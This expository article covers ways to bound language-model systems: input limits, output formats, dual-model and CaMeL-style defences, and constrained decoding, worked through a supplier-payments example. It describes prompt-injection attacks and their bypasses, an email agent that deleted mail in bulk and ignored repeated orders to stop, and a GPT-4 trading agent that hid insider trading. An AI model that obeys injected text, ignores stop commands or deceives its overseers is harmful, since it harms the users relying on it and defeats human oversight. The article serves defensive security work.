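# Ways to bound language model systems: limits on input, output, inference steps, model size and the work done in each call

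## What a bound on a language model system is

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Most products that use one surround it with ordinary software that gives it documents, records the conversation and carries out actions such as sending an email or moving money. A bound on such a system is a limit that holds regardless of what the model would otherwise do. For example, a program imposes a bound if it accepts only "yes" or "no" from the model and discards everything else, or if it shuts the model off after ten steps. Bounds are appealing because engineers can often prove what a short piece of conventional code will let through, whereas nobody can yet prove how a large model will behave on a new input. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) set out a research programme based on this idea, with the goal of "predictably boundable systems".

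### How a language model produces text

A model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of one. One run of the network from input to output is a forward pass, and in a standard model each pass yields one token. The pass starts from the context, meaning all the text the model can read at that moment, and ends with a numerical score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token w has score u(w), its probability is

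p(w) = exp(u(w)) / Σ exp(u(v))

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the context and runs the network again. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four: "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the draw lands on "all", the next pass reads "So long and thanks for all", and the process repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

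A call is one request to a model, which takes in a prompt and returns a finished reply, usually after many forward passes. The model keeps no memory between calls, so a long conversation is a series of calls in which software pastes the earlier exchanges into each new prompt. This software, called the scaffold, builds the prompts, runs the tools and passes on the results. The prompts normally begin with a system prompt, a standing text in which the developer sets out the model's role. When a model "sends an email", it writes text in an agreed format that names the email tool and supplies an address and a message, and the scaffold reads that text and sends the email. An agent is a model in a scaffold that repeats this process, adding each result to the context for the next call. Everything such a model does to the outside world therefore passes through code that somebody else wrote, and most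 bounds are applied in that code.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text, called the chain of thought, is part of the computation. Within one forward pass, information can only move upwards through the layers of the network, so in a model with L layers it travels at most L steps, as *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains. A written token enters the first layer on the next pass and carries the intermediate result back into the network. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, compare the chain of thought to working memory for this reason. Unwritten reasoning is the computation that happens inside the network without appearing as text. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure how long a chain of unwritten reasoning a given architecture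 permits.

### A payments desk without limits

Suppose a company's payments desk receives 1,000 supplier emails a day: invoices, reminders, queries and notices of changed bank details. For each email, a language model system must choose whether to pay, hold the payment or ask a person. The company's records, which are kept outside the mailbox, list each supplier's bank account and open purchase orders.

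The unbounded version of this system is one large agent. It can read the whole mailbox, write free text, use payment tools that accept any amount and any account number, and run until it reports that the work is finished. It would probably do well on most days. It can find last Tuesday's email in which a supplier agreed to a discount, and write back to ask for a missing order number.

Some possible failures are simple mistakes. The agent might pay an invoice twice because it takes the reminder for a new bill, or read 1.250 as 1.25 when the supplier meant 1,250. With no step limit, it can also keep repeating the same steps at the company's expense. And since all the emails share one context, an early misunderstanding can affect how the agent handles every later email.

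Fraud by prompt injection is a worse risk. An attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a line in white type at the foot of an invoice stating that the head of finance has approved a new bank account. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a naive agent that finds the month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. One malicious file among the invoices could get it to read other files and send their contents to the attacker. For email assistants, the paper adds the risks that an attacker could send messages in the user's name and delete or hide important mail. The payments agent is exposed to all of these risks and can also empty the account.

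*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) traces this sort of danger to a combination of three things. To leak a secret, an agent needs access to private information, exposure to untrusted instructions and a channel to the outside. The payments agent has all three, so only the model's own judgement protects the company's money from instructions in a stranger's email.

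### Why an instruction is not a bound

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent in the system prompt never to pay into a new account without asking a person. This is a soft limit, one that developers ask or train the model to respect but that the model could break. An instruction can lower the probability of a forbidden reply but cannot reduce it to zero, because the softmax formula uses the exponential of each token's score, which is greater than zero for any finite score. Under plain random sampling a model can produce any token, in Jurafsky and Martin's words, "just with smaller chances". Common sampling settings do discard the least likely tokens, but they select them by probability, regardless of what the rule forbids. If the agent broke the rule on one email in a thousand, independently each time, the probability of at least one breach in a day of 1,000 emails would be 1 − 0.999^1000,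 or about 63%.

An instruction can also disappear from the context. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, told an email agent called OpenClaw to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was too big for the context, so the scaffold compacted the earlier text into a shorter version that left out the instruction. The agent began deleting mail in bulk and continued despite repeated messages telling it to stop, according to the post and screenshot that Willison (2026) reproduced. Ahmed (2026) reported in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that Yue had to run to the computer to halt it and called the episode a "rookie mistake". A payments desk with 1,000 emails a day would fill a context in much the same way.

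Long conversations can weaken a model's compliance with an instruction even when the instruction is still in its context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) tested eight models on instructions to do something and instructions not to do something. Compliance with the first kind stayed at or near 100% at every depth of conversation. The clearest decay was in compliance with a ban on bullet points, which is not a safety rule, but most safety rules are also prohibitions. Models also follow requests to economise poorly. In *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of tool use under stated constraints, every model broke some constraint in more than half of the cases. The resource limit they broke most often was the one on the number of tool calls, which a counter in the scaffold would have enforced exactly.

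*Concordat* (2026) compares the two approaches most directly. In its tests, a customer-service agent had to get an explicit yes from the customer before changing any record. The standard agent had this rule as an instruction. For the second agent, the scaffold withheld the tools that change records until the customer had said yes. When customers pressured it, the standard agent made unconfirmed changes in 29 of 128 task-runs with Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, and in 13 of 50 tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The second agent made none. With cooperative customers, neither agent broke the rule, and there were also no breaches in 20 tasks with the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5. The exact rates come from weak or ageing models and will likely fall. But an instruction that can fail under pressure is poor protection against fraud, because fraudsters will pressure the agent.

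Researchers in automated planning have long made the same distinction under other names. *U-Define* (2026) separates hard constraints, which a valid solution must satisfy, from soft constraints, which include rules that nothing systematically enforces.

### Training and filters

Training a model to behave well has one advantage over instructing it, because what the model learns is stored in its weights and cannot drop out of the context. Training is still a soft limit, since it too works by shifting probabilities, and it has to serve several aims at once. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) notes that standard training on human feedback has no mechanism to stop helpfulness from overriding safety when the two conflict. It describes a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader under pressure from its manager, traded on inside information and then hid the reason. Strong prohibitions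 in the system prompt made the deception less frequent but did not eliminate it.

A filter checks a model's output for bad cases. Many filters are language models themselves. They make an attacker's job harder, since the attack must get past two systems, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues class them as heuristics that cannot guarantee to stop every attack. Checking only the results after the model has acted can also miss bad actions. In the first *Concordat* run with Haiku under pressure, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still earned full marks from the benchmark, because the database had ended up in the expected state.

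Some checks on output do qualify as bounds. For example, code can refuse any payment to an account missing from the supplier records. It runs before the money moves and applies a rule that no wording can alter. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) extends the idea to rules about order, such as no payment before an approval, and checks each tool call while the model is still generating it. One way to sort such cases is to imagine that an attacker picks every token the model writes. The instruction and the training would then give no protection, and the filter might fail. The account check would still work, provided that the code has no bugs and the records are correct.

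### Where a bound can go

There are five places to put a bound, and each restricts a different quantity.

| Place | What the bound restricts | On the payments desk |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Information received | The model sees one email and that supplier's record, and no other mail |
| What comes out | Information emitted | The scaffold accepts only "pay", "hold" or "ask" |
| How many steps run | Serial computation, in which each step builds on the last | The scaffold ends the call after a fixed number of tokens or tool uses |
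| How large the model is | Stored knowledge and skill | A small model that can read invoices and do little else |
| How much of the task one call sees | Scope of the subtask | One call extracts the amount, another compares it with the order |

The last row is decomposition, which means splitting a task into parts and giving each to a separate call with its own limited context. Hyland and colleagues use a slightly different list: limits on an agent's information, computation, authority and affordances (the actions open to it). Authority and affordances both fall under output here, because a model acts only through text that the scaffold is built to act on. The places overlap in practice. For example, a cap on the chain of thought restricts both output and steps. Size differs from the others because the operator sets it by choosing a model, and it only loosely predicts what the system can do,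 since two models of the same size can differ a good deal in skill.

### What a bound buys and what it costs

The first reason to bound a system is to limit the worst case. Suppose that when the model answers "pay", the payment software sends the amount on the matching purchase order to the account on file, once per order. Even if an attacker controlled every answer the model gave, the company could lose at most the total of its open orders, and the money would go to suppliers it already deals with. An accountant can calculate that total before the system runs. An attacker who controlled the unbounded agent could send the company's whole balance to anyone.

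The second reason is that bounded behaviour is easier to predict and inspect. Staff can replay last month's emails, count how often the system answered "pay" and find every case where a person would have answered differently. They can't do the same count on free text from an agent that moves freely through the mailbox. Splitting the work also helps because, as Hyland and colleagues argue, a monitor can log and check the messages between the parts. This is relevant to monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing, usually by reading its chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues think that current models must write down part of any sufficiently long reasoning, but they warn that the written part may leave out what is incriminating.

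Bounding a system reduces what it can do, by an amount that varies a great deal from task to task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that finds and sorts files on a computer. Restricting it to a fixed menu of commands makes it immune to injected instructions, but also removes most of what made a language model useful for searching. A database agent that never sees the results of its queries cannot judge whether they answer the question. But they expect that an email assistant would lose little in most uses if its plan of action were fixed before it read any mail. In *Concordat*, the bound took away almost no capability when customers cooperated. With Haiku, both agents passed 44 of 50 tasks, and the bounded one was slightly cheaper to run ($1.49 against $1.70).

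On the payments desk, the loss would mainly be extra work for staff. A model that sees one email at a time cannot find the agreed discount, and a model with three possible answers cannot write to the supplier about it, so the right answer becomes "ask". If this happens with one email in five, staff have 200 emails to deal with every day. A system that always answered "ask" would stay within every bound in the table but save the company no work.

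## Limiting what the model is shown

The scaffold assembles every prompt, so it can control what the model reads. A call cannot leak a record it never received, and a line in a supplier's email cannot influence a call whose prompt omits that email. Both guarantees hold however the model behaves. They don't cover what the model does with the text it receives, such as the emails that some call on the payments desk has to read.

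### Why injected instructions work

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command and the database runs part of that text as code. Language models have the same weakness because they receive the user's request and, for example, a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens. Nobody has found a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part and treat the rest purely as data.

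Newer models resist most known attacks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran each model on 949 attacked tasks in an extension of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking, Slack and travel tasks while some of the data they read contains injected instructions. Without added protection, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of runs with GPT-4.1, 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and none with GPT-5.5. But these results may not hold against a fraudster, who can keep rewriting an email until one version works, because a benchmark's attacks are fixed. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that in large-scale tests, attackers who adapted their methods succeeded against every frontier model tested.

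### Smaller prompts

A prompt template with typed fields restricts input most tightly. One call on the payments desk might always use the same question: "Does an invoice for [amount] in [currency] match an order for [amount] in [currency]?" Code fills in the fields and accepts only numbers and three-letter currency codes, so the fields can't contain an instruction. If suppliers entered their figures in a web form, no model would need to read their prose.

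The scaffold can also show each call only the records it needs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a booking assistant should see which hours in a calendar are free but not the event descriptions, where someone could hide an instruction. For the agent that collects a month's invoices, they would send each file to a separate call that answers only whether the file is an invoice. The agent could then wrongly include a malicious file, but that file cannot affect the others.

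Clearing the context between calls stops one document from affecting the next. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) builds this into a small programming language for agents. A "fork" command copies the conversation, runs one task in the copy and discards the copy. In the paper's example, the program gives the model instructions for extracting a British postcode once, then forks the conversation for each address. If the payments desk did this for each email, a line asking the model to trust all later mail from the same sender would be deleted with that email's copy.

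A cap on context length adds less security than one might expect. A model's context window is the most text it can process in one call, and *You don't need long context* (2026) puts it at about 256,000 tokens or more for many frontier models. If the desk's emails average 500 tokens, a day's mail comes to 500,000 tokens. A cap of 4,000 would keep nearly all of it out of any one call, but a hostile line in white type could still fit because it needs only about 20 tokens. The scaffold also has to cut text to stay under the cap, and in Summer Yue's case it cut the instruction not to act. It is safer to insert the rules again in every prompt and shorten only the documents.

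### Separating reading from acting

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed using one model to read untrusted text and another to act. The privileged model takes the user's requests, plans the work and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, which he calls the controller, passes material between them.

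Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model has the controller fetch it. The controller stores the email as $VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name. When the privileged model requests a summary of $VAR1, the controller pastes the email into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the reply as $VAR2. The privileged model then has the controller display $VAR2. An instruction hidden in the email could ruin the summary, but the privileged model, which has the tools, receives only the user's request and the two variable names. Willison would pass the quarantined model's output directly to the privileged model only where code can check it, for instance against a fixed list of categories.

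He called his own design "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. The protection fails if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model, or if someone tricks the user into pasting hostile text into a request.

Debenedetti and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, found a further gap in 2025. In their example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the address, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address, and an instruction planted there can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the plan but sends the document to the attacker.

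### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL to close this gap. Suppose a member of staff asks it to pay the latest invoice from a supplier called Harlow Paper. Before anything opens the email, the privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
email   = latest_email("Harlow Paper")
amount  = quarantined("find the amount due", email, type=number)
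account = quarantined("find the bank account", email, type=account)
pay(account, amount)
```

A special interpreter then runs the program line by line, calling the quarantined model where the program specifies and storing each answer in a variable. An injection that reaches the quarantined model can change the value in a variable, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, but it cannot send instructions back to the planner. In this program, it could change the amount or the account but could not add a fifth line that emails the supplier list to a stranger.

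The interpreter also attaches labels to the data, called capabilities, which record where each value came from and who may read it. Anything computed from the email inherits the email's label, so both the amount and the account count as untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy written in ordinary code. If the policy requires the account to come from the company's own records, the interpreter blocks the payment or sends it to a person for approval. The check depends on where the account number came from, so the result is the same even if the number is correct, and regardless of how the email is worded.

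A better plan would look up the account in the supplier records. The amount is harder because it always comes from the supplier. A policy that kept all untrusted data out of payments would block every invoice, but allowing amounts through would also allow false ones.

### What the protection costs

Reruns of CaMeL in 2026 show that its results depend heavily on the policy. Garby and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models. With the policy checks on, no attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 ordinary runs with each model. With the checks off, it completed about twice as many, and some attacks succeeded. They report a similar loss for TypeGuard, another system that tracks where data come from, which completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on all four of AgentDojo's settings.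 None of 629 attacks succeeded, and CaMeL completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own defence, which lets the agent choose each step after seeing the previous result, completed 59.

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies, so their figures measure the effect of planning before seeing the data. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, task success fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Better planners reduce the drop, but they can't anticipate everything. Most failures came from committing to a plan too early. In some tasks, the need for another step only became clear from the result of an earlier one. In others, part of the system couldn't find data for the machine or dates in the request and returned data for different ones, and the system still followed the original plan.

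Garby and colleagues tried to recover the lost tasks with an explicit override. The planner in their agent can "endorse" a piece of untrusted data so that it passes a policy check, but must decide to do so while writing the program, before any untrusted text arrives. The agent completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on, and attacks succeeded in only two of the 1,296 runs that were attacked. In both of those runs, the user had told the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. Labels cannot prevent this because the user has asked the agent to follow the file's instructions. To stop these attacks, the agent would have to judge that the request itself looked suspicious.

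The guarantee also depends on the interpreter being correct. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL labels a variable as secret when a branch that depends on a secret changes it, but not when the program skips that branch, even though the unchanged value can reveal just as much. In two of their CaMeL runs, both on the same task and with the policies off, the planner was told to follow a file's instructions precisely. It wrote a loop that read each instruction and called the matching tool, which gave control back to whoever wrote the file. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing Python with a purpose-built language that has bounded loops and simple conditions, so that engineers can check a plan more thoroughly before it runs.

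### Six designs and their trade-offs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues place CaMeL among six designs that follow the principle that untrusted text, once an agent has read it, must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

| Design | What injected text can still do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector: the model picks from set actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it sits in the results | Developers must foresee every useful action |
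| Plan, then execute | Change the content of a planned action, such as the body of an email | The agent cannot choose a step in light of the last result |
| Map-reduce: a separate call reads each document | Distort the answer about its own document | The task must split cleanly by document |
| Dual model | Corrupt whatever the quarantined model returns | The planner works without seeing the data |
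| Code, then execute (CaMeL's design) | Corrupt values inside the program | The planner must write a working program in advance |
| Context minimisation: software deletes the user's prompt after the first step | Influence that first step | The final reply cannot respond to details in the request |

The last design guards against instructions that a user plants in a request. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to give a large discount, the model first turns the request into a database search. The software then deletes the request, and the model writes its reply from the search results alone. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining several designs and building agents for specific jobs, since they doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current kinds of model can offer reliable guarantees.

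It is hard to limit what an agent sees when it operates a computer through the screen, because it normally looks at the screen before every click. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write branches in advance for everything the agent might meet, such as a cookie banner or a failed click. Their plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Agents using these plans kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. An attacker cannot add a branch but can influence which one the program takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, an advertisement can imitate a cookie banner, so that the agent clicks to close it and lands on a malicious site.

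Connecting several protected agents creates another vulnerability. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that one CaMeL agent could paste untrusted text into its request to a second agent, whose planner would then treat the text as a trusted instruction. They stopped this by sending instructions and data through separate channels and having the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

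### Inputs too short to hold an attack

An older proposal uses much smaller inputs. It is part of iterated amplification, a plan to train AI systems on the judgement of an overseer, at first a person, who answers hard questions by passing parts of them to copies of the system. Some text, such as a clever argument or a threat, might turn an overseer against the task, and a corrupted copy could spread that text to the others. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano hoped to prevent this by splitting every question into pieces simpler than the simplest attack.

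He measured the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

where µ(Q) is the probability that a random but well-meaning way of inventing questions would produce Q. A part is usually simpler than the whole because many questions share it. "When did this happen?" could come up in a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the effects of the Spanish flu. By Christiano's calculation, if a question splits into 16 parts, each part must discard about five bits of information about the original. He expected somebody to find a better definition.

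He also estimated how many inputs people could test. Ten people writing a question every 30 seconds would produce about two million a year, and he thought that concentrating on likely attacks would make this as good as testing 100 million at random. He felt "pretty safe" assuming that 10^8 inputs contained no attack and "pretty unsafe" at 10^30. Saunders, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, called a person working under such a limit a low-bandwidth overseer and put the range at 10 to 38 words of typical English. He noted that with so few possible inputs, one could record the overseer's answer to each in a lookup table and replace the overseer with it. Low-bandwidth overseers could therefore do a task only if many copies of such a table could.

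Many tasks seem to need more than that. Wei Dai, who took part in the same discussions, gave the example of translation. A bilingual person translates a sentence by reading all of it and drawing on knowledge they can't put into words, and this knowledge is lost if each person sees only a fragment. Christiano accepted that translations would get worse and that the system might end up recommending a dictionary, but he hoped it could still learn to use outside experts safely. Saunders became more nervous about the whole approach because it would require people to work out explicitly how to reason in tiny steps.

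Counting the possible inputs is useful even without the larger plan. When a privileged model receives only validated fields, an attacker controls only what goes into those fields, however long the developer's instructions are. An amount field that accepts any sum below €1 million, to the cent, has 10^8 possible values, which is the size Christiano felt safe with. A 40-letter payment reference has about 10^57, far beyond the size that worried him, so one free-text field can undo the benefit of several strict ones.

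### Too little context and too much

Short inputs can also improve accuracy. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant text between the facts and the question in short mathematics, coding and general-knowledge problems. They checked separately whether the model could still recite the original problem word for word. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy fell by 24.2% compared with the short versions. Across five models, accuracy fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, even though the models could still find the relevant facts.

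The size of the effect varied widely. When the filler was 30,000 tokens of blank space, Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 points on the general-knowledge test and GPT-4o lost one. Gemini improved on school mathematics. These models are all old, and the figures are weak evidence of how much a model from late 2026 would lose. *SCOUT* (2026) reports that later models find a single planted fact in a long text almost perfectly, but cites tests from 2024 and 2025 in which accuracy dropped when the key information was only implied or was scattered across the document.

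So cutting irrelevant text often leaves accuracy unchanged or improves it, but cutting relevant text causes the errors that Peters-Gill and colleagues saw. It is hard to tell in advance which text is relevant. Du and colleagues had some success asking the model to copy out the relevant passages and then answer from a new, short prompt containing only those, which raised GPT-4o's score on a long-context benchmark by up to 4%. This does not defend against prompt injection, because the model still reads the full text when it selects the passages and may copy the attacker's instructions too.

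### The payments desk with limited input

Suppose the desk now handles each email in a fresh context. A quarantined model reads the email and fills in an order number and an amount. A fixed program looks up the supplier's bank account in the company's records and makes the payment.

| What arrives | What the input limits do | What else the desk needs |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden request for other suppliers' prices | Stop it: the call has no other supplier's record and no way to send one | Nothing |
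| A hidden order to pay a new account | Stop it: the program never takes an account from an email | Correct supplier records |
| A line telling the model to approve all later mail from the sender | Stop it: the context disappears after each email | Nothing |
| An invoice for €9,400 against an order for €4,900 | Let it through: 9,400 is a valid amount | A comparison with the order |
| A convincing invoice for an open order that never arrived | Let it through | A check against delivery records |
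| A notice of changed bank details | Keep it from changing the records | A person who phones the supplier on a known number |

The false amount gets through whether the supplier typed 9,400 or a hidden instruction made the model misread 4,900. In both cases the field contains a valid number labelled untrusted, and the desk cannot reject every such number without rejecting every invoice. The desk needs a second figure that the sender does not control. If the program pays the amount on the purchase order, a false invoice cannot raise the payment, but someone must then handle genuine extra charges such as freight.

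Developers can recover some of the context lost under a strict one-email limit. If they know that suppliers sometimes agree to discounts by email, they can add a step in which the quarantined model reads the supplier's recent messages and returns a percentage between 0 and 100. This step would catch last Tuesday's discount but miss an offer of a free replacement, because nobody created a field for one.

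## Limiting the form and amount of output

The percentage field limits output as well as input, because the model that reads the supplier's messages can return only a number. Output limits can fix the form of an answer, as this one does, or cap how much information leaves the system.

### Constrained decoding

The simplest way to enforce a form is to wait for the finished reply and discard it if it doesn't fit. Constrained decoding enforces the form while the model writes. The developer supplies a grammar, which is a set of rules that defines every valid answer, or a schema, which lists the fields an answer must contain and the type of value each accepts. Before each new token, a program called a parser reads the answer so far and returns the tokens that could still lead to a valid answer, as *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes. The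 software sets the probability of every other token to zero, a step known as masking, and rescales the rest. If A is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of a token w in A is

q(w) = p(w) / Σ p(v)

where p is the model's own probability and the sum runs over every token v in A.

Suppose the payments desk allows the model to answer only "pay", "hold" or "ask". The model gives these probabilities of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the other 0.50 goes to words that would open a sentence, such as "The". Masking removes those words and doubles the probabilities of the three answers, to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. An injected line can still influence which of the three the model gives, but it can't make the model give any other answer.

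The masking software needs the model's probabilities at every step. OpenAI did not give customers these probabilities in 2023, but it now offers to do the masking itself. Masking used to slow models down noticeably, but *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports speeds close to those of unconstrained output, after some preparation for each grammar.

Masking guarantees only the form of the output, so the false amount of €9,400 would still pass. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this case "wrong answer, valid schema".

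### How masking distorts a model's choices

Masking checks whether a token can lead to a valid answer but ignores how likely the model was to continue that way, so it can change the relative probabilities of whole answers. Suppose the desk accepts only "hold" and "pay now". Without a mask, the model would write "hold" 40% of the time, "pay later" 54% and "pay now" 6%. Its first word is therefore "pay" 60% of the time, which the mask allows because "pay now" is valid. The mask then blocks "later", so the model has to write "now", and the desk pays 60% of the time. If the scaffold had instead discarded invalid replies and tried again, the desk would have paid on 6 of every 46 valid replies, or 13%.

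Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, showed the effect in a real model. They asked Mixtral, an open model, for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, and it produced one about 90% of the time. When they imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1, the share ending in 1 fell to 30%. The model began with 0 about half the time, and the grammar then forced it to finish 00000. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, work out the same case for a model with no preference between the digits. The grammar allows 17 strings, so each should have a probability of 1/17, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

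Trying again until a reply is valid, called rejection sampling, exactly preserves the relative probabilities the model gives to valid replies, but no one can know in advance how many attempts it will take. Park and colleagues aim for the same result with fewer wasted attempts, a problem they call grammar-aligned decoding. The exact solution multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing freely from that token, would finish with a valid answer. In the payment example this chance is 1 after "hold" and 0.1 after "pay", so the weights are 0.40 and 0.06, which again gives "pay" a probability of 13%.

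For a realistic grammar, nobody can calculate that chance, because it depends on every possible continuation. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, estimates it from earlier attempts. It starts with ordinary masking, records how much probability the mask removed along each path it has tried, and lowers its estimate for the tokens that led there. The estimates approach the exact values as the number of attempts grows, but the first answer is no better than with plain masking. Özgü and colleagues found ASAp up to 20 times slower than masking. They instead trained a small model, once per grammar, to predict the correction from the parser's state. Averaged across grammars and using a standard measure of distance, their best versions brought the output four to five times closer to the correct distribution than masking did, and took at most 25% longer.

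For a desk with three possible answers, listing them in the prompt is usually enough, because the model then puts little probability on anything else. Leaving them out is a mistake even if a grammar restricts the output. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick found in *The Format Tax* (2026) that enforcing a grammar the prompt doesn't describe produced incoherent text.

### Strict formats and accuracy

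Researchers have argued since 2024 over whether strict formats make models reason worse. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, tested five small models of the time on free text and on formats such as JSON, which arranges data in named fields. Scores on reasoning tasks fell with the formats, and usually fell further when the format was stricter. One cause was the order of the fields. When GPT-3.5 Turbo had to join the last letters of several names, its JSON replies always put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning couldn't inform the answer. On classification tasks, such as picking a diagnosis from 49 diseases, the strict format often did as well as free text or better. Choosing between "pay", "hold" and "ask" is also classification, although it may take some reasoning.

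In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt replied on behalf of .txt, a company that develops software for constrained output. He found that a JSON prompt in the study told the model to "use the tool" without mentioning JSON or naming a tool. When he reran three of the tasks on one of the models with better prompts, the structured answers scored slightly higher on each (0.78 against 0.77, 0.77 against 0.73 and 0.44 against 0.41). The company has a commercial interest in this result, but the fault in the prompt is plain. An independent check, *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), also found major flaws in the study, but still concluded that strict formats can hurt performance.

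Later work separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it by masking, and the results conflict. Across six open models, Lee and colleagues found that the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average and that masking lowered it by another 1.6. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) attributes most of the loss to masking and puts the loss from the request at between 0.2 and 5.2 points. In November, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that the request had little effect. Masking lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b, but by 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024. Because the effect varies so much between models, a developer has to test the model they plan to use.

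Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking cannot reduce accuracy when the reasoning is fixed and the grammar allows the correct answer. At each step, masking divides the probability of the next correct token by the total probability of the allowed tokens. That total is at most 1, so the probability of the correct answer can only rise or stay the same. In their experiments on small open models, ruling out impossible answers, for example by requiring exactly four letters when the question listed four names, raised accuracy by up to 17.4%. The proof does not cover masking the reasoning itself, which may explain some of the losses in other studies.

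It also treats all failures alike, as do benchmarks that score both an unusable reply and a wrong one as zero. On the payments desk, however, a wrong reply can send money, while an unusable one goes to a person. In the "pay later" example, masking left the probability of "hold" at 40%, as the proof requires, and turned 54 unusable replies in every 100 into payments. A developer can guard against this by checking how much probability the mask removes. After "pay", it removed 90%, which is a good reason to ask a person.

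### Reasoning first, format last

Stronger models often lose no accuracy when they have to answer in a fixed format. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did about as well in JSON as in free text, or slightly better. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) found no measurable loss for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on hard mathematics problems, but Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. The schemas may explain why the two results for Haiku differ. Fan's made the model restate the problem, list the known values and verify its steps, and many replies hit the length limit before reaching an answer. Lee and colleagues' schema had one field for reasoning and one for the answer. Even strong models may lose a little on problems near the limit of their ability. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96.2% of 133 competition problems in free text and 91.0% in JSON, a difference of seven problems.

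The worst results come from formats that leave no room to reason. Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to reply only by filling in the fields of a tool call, and its score fell from 60% to 10%. The remedy is to let the model reason in free text and constrain only the final answer. When Haiku 4.5 did this in Fan's tests, it regained about 80% of what it had lost under the stricter format.

There are several ways to let a model reason freely and still constrain the format of its answer. Lee and colleagues used two calls, one to solve the problem and one to put the solution into the required format. This significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two, but used roughly twice as many tokens. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) use one call: the model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, and the software then starts masking tokens that would break the format. In the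 group's later tests, this added fewer than 15 tokens. *CRANE* (2025) extends the output grammar to include space for reasoning.

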